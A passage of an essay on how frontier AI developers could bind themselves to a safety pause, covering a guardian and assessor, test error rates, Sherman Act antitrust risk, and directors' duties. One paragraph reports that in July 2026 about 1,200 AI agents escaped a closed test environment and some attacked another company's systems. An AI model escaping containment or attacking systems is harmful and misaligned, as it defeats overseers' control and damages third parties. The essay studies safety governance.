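5. A breach by one developer does not free the others. The guardian may release them, ask a court to stop the developer in breach, and give that developer's deposit to safety research.
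6. The rules bind any company that buys a developer or takes over its models. If the guardian closes, a court names a successor.

The test imitates an incident from July 2026. According to the law firm Holland & Knight, about 1,200 of OpenAI's AI agents escaped a closed test environment, and hundreds of them attacked the systems of another company, Hugging Face. A real contract would need many more tests and a much longer definition of "break out".

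If Alder's model fails, the third rule makes every developer stop. If only Alder had to stop, it would fall behind for having taken the test, while the others might be using the same flawed methods. A developer that was far behind could abuse this rule by deliberately submitting a bad model to hold up the leaders. The fourth rule limits the damage, because the guardian can release Birch the same day if Birch's newest model has already passed.

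The assessor needs to see what the developers are doing. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised embedded evaluators partly for this purpose. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, says their role includes verifying that a company follows its safety commitments, and he compares them to the supervisors regulators place in banks. Mowshowitz thinks the evaluators have not received the full access the companies promised, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property. An assessor with similarly limited access could certify a result on the model it was shown and miss a larger model in training.

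Suppose Elm ignores the pause. If its breach automatically freed the rest, any one developer could end the pause for all five, which is why the street's agreement about wood stoves was so fragile. If the rest could never withdraw, the careful developers would have to stay paused while Elm pulled ahead, and they would probably have refused to sign. The draft borrows the rule that a serious breach makes a contract voidable, but lets the guardian decide whether to release the others, because the developers themselves would nearly always choose to resume. The guardian could first try to stop Elm in court, and release the others if that failed.

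The test may also be wrong. Suppose, with invented figures, that it fails a safe model 5% of the time and that each developer submits four models a year, for 20 in total. If all 20 are safe, the chance of at least one needless pause in a year is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. If the assessor certifies a failure only when a model fails twice, that chance drops to about 5%. But dangerous models then also get a second chance to pass, so if a single test misses 10% of them, the pair will miss 19%. These figures assume that the two results are independent. If the closed network itself is faulty, the second run will probably repeat the mistake.

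While a certificate stands, the developers must obey it even if they think the assessor made an error. If each could resume once it was convinced that the test was wrong, it would again have the power to release itself. They can ask the assessor to withdraw the certificate, which would remove the grounds for the pause, so nobody would need a release. If they think the test measures the wrong thing, they can ask the guardian to lift the pause. If a dangerous model passes the test, the draft requires nothing, though any developer may still pause on its own.

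### The antitrust problem

The rule that the promises start when all five developers have signed is also the rule most likely to get them sued. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Holland & Knight warn that courts could treat an agreement to slow AI development as a restriction on output. If its only purpose were to limit competition, it would be a "naked" restriction, which is illegal without further inquiry, and a safety justification would probably not change that. If it were part of a legitimate collaboration, courts would weigh its benefits against its harms.

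One of the cases the firm cites, *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), is uncomfortably close. Engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, and the Supreme Court rejected the defence.

On 18 September 2026, four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. According to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*, they argue that a slowdown would reduce the value of their subscriptions and that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous". They rely mainly on Amodei's 12 September essay about "pacing the frontier" and his rivals' favourable replies. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, notes that the complaint contains no internal documents and describes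 an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public".

This resembles the open expressions of willingness that, on Gilbert's account, make an agreement. But the heads of two companies can agree *that* the industry should slow down without agreeing *to* slow down, just as two smokers can agree that they ought to stop without agreeing to stop. American courts look for a conscious commitment to a common scheme, and praise for an essay may not be enough to show one.

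The draft clause would remove that defence, because five signatures on one set of rules are plain evidence of a common scheme. The more firmly developers bind themselves to each other, the easier it is to prove that they have an agreement. Making the promises to the guardian wouldn't necessarily help, because courts have found illegal agreements among competitors who each dealt with the same middleman.

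A one-way promise is legally safer than a joint agreement. Arab48's *دعوى أميركية تتهم عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالتواطؤ لإبطاء التطوير* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs asked the court to forbid joint limits on the pace of development, computing power and release dates, but to let each company take its own safety measures. Even if they won everything they asked for, Alder could apparently still promise the guardian to pause when its own model failed, if it had decided to do so independently. Developers could turn the draft into five such promises by deleting the condition that all must sign and making each failure stop only the developer whose model failed. They would lose the reassurance that their rivals were bound too.

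Amodei had foreseen the difficulty and suggested that the government could help arrange discussions between developers, or at least issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that developers need not wait for an exemption to begin, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. Stan explains that the plaintiffs use both statements, treating the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the risk and the decision to proceed without one as evidence of intent. Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reports that by early October AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about an exemption broader than Amodei's waiver, which would allow a coordinated slowdown.

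The administration was not keen. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the FTC, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would protect the leading companies from new competitors. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* describes similar doubts among lawmakers and smaller technology companies. Stanley Woodward, the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, was more welcoming. He thought existing law allowed some cooperation on safety, and he offered to meet any leading developer with a concern.

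Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* suggests that developers could use the department's business-review process, in which companies describe a plan and ask whether the department would challenge it. A favourable answer would protect them less than an exemption, because it wouldn't stop customers or state governments from suing. The 2014 official guidance that Woodward had in mind as a template is also about sharing technical information on cyber threats, which is very different from deciding together when to train a model. But Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, thinks existing law gives developers more room for joint safety work than the debate about a waiver suggests.

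Only Congress could give the draft clause a secure exemption. But if Congress were willing to pass one, it could also require the pause directly, and the developers would not need an agreement. They may lawfully lobby together for such a law.

### Whether directors may sign

Holland & Knight also list directors' duties among the risks of a pacing agreement. A shareholder might object that the directors had given away decisions they should make themselves. Directors routinely give up some decisions, though. For example, a company that borrows money often promises the bank not to sell certain assets. If directors reasonably judge that a pause clause will help the company, for example by reassuring customers, courts will usually not second-guess them.

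A veto over central decisions is riskier. Anthropic is incorporated in Delaware (*Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026). In 2024 a Delaware judge struck down much of a contract that required the board of the investment bank Moelis to get the founder's approval before making most major decisions. Within months, the legislature responded by letting companies make such contracts with their shareholders. A guardian might therefore want to own a share in each developer, as Anthropic's trust already owns one in Anthropic.

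Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' interests with a public benefit. They therefore have more room to accept a costly pause, but the public has no right to demand one. Under Delaware law, the directors owe no duty to the people meant to benefit, and only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue them for neglecting the benefit. The L.A. Times notes that Anthropic's filing offers no assurance that the company will achieve its purpose.

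### Whom to trust with the release

A guardian that the developers paid every year would have a reason to please them. The developers could instead endow it at the start, and its members could agree not to work for a developer for some years after leaving. Keeping the assessor separate from the guardian adds some protection, though less if the same pressure affects both, as the price of gas affected all five households.

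Governments are open to pressure too. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that Amodei's plan for legislation makes the regulator a single point of failure. In remarks relayed by Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he says that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but doesn't address how to align the officials who would control it. He also thinks the rules would favour large developers that can afford lawyers. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, has the opposite worry, that the industry would police itself, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed to slow it.

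These objections conflict, and no choice of guardian answers both completely. A guardian with narrow powers can do less harm. Le Pogam's regulator could block any model it disliked, but the guardian in the draft can't start a pause alone, because the assessor must first certify a failure. The guardian could still refuse to lift a pause unless a developer did it a favour. The draft should therefore require it to publish reasons for a refusal as well as for a release, and let an arbitrator overrule a refusal that had nothing to do with safety.

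A body chosen by the developers also has a weak claim to speak for the public. Ann was already managing her aunt's affairs when she accepted a promise on her aunt's behalf, but nobody has asked the guardian to manage the public's affairs. An elected legislature has a better claim, and it could pass on some of its authority by appointing the guardian's members. Without something like that, it would be more honest to say that the developers owe the pause to the guardian and hope that the public will benefit. The guardian could still hold them to it, as the son in Hart's example could insist that his friend look after his mother.

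Developers also worry about binding themselves to rules that later evidence will make foolish. Amodei's views show how quickly the case for a pause can change. He thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. He compares studying them to experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. By 2026 he thought the models were an excellent source of such lessons and that developers should slow down to study them. A test written in 2023 might well have looked for the wrong thing.

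The possibility of new evidence is a good objection to a commitment that nobody can end. It is a weaker objection to letting someone else end it, since a guardian can take new evidence into account just as a board can. The guardian will usually know less than the developer and take longer to decide, which are real disadvantages. But a developer that can persuade no one else that the evidence has changed may simply want to continue training.

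### Whether a company can keep a resolution

If developers can't find a suitable promisee, they might have to rely on resolve. A resolution helps Ann because on Friday she remembers what she decided on Monday and refuses to reopen the question. But by the time a company is tempted to break its resolution, the people who made it may have left. If a new chief executive who never thought a pause was sensible drops it, she isn't weak-willed in Holton's sense, because the resolution wasn't hers.

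The *company* could still be weak-willed if it has procedures that serve the same purpose as Ann's refusal. Its board might agree to reconsider a pause only at two meetings three months apart, and only because of new evidence about the danger, not because a rival had launched a product. These rules would keep the question closed when competition made reopening it most attractive, and they would still apply to new directors. If the board then scrapped the pause a week after a rival's launch, it would make sense to accuse the company of giving in, even if every director had joined that month.

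Anthropic's filing includes a provision that could have a similar effect. Once most of the founders have left and their special shares no longer exist, KSL reports, the board will divide into three groups of similar size whose members serve three-year terms. A single annual election could then replace only about a third of the board. This slows changes of leadership, but it protects a resolution only if the remaining directors still believe in it. They will also face new pressure because, as ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) observes, a stock-market listing will test the company's commitment against the demand for profits.

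Whoever can adopt such procedures can usually repeal them, so Hobbes's argument applies to the board as much as to Ann. A promise to a guardian is different because the company owes it to someone else. Even if the directors who signed it have all retired and their successors do not want to pause, the company still owes the guardian the pause, just as it still owes the bank the money that former directors borrowed.
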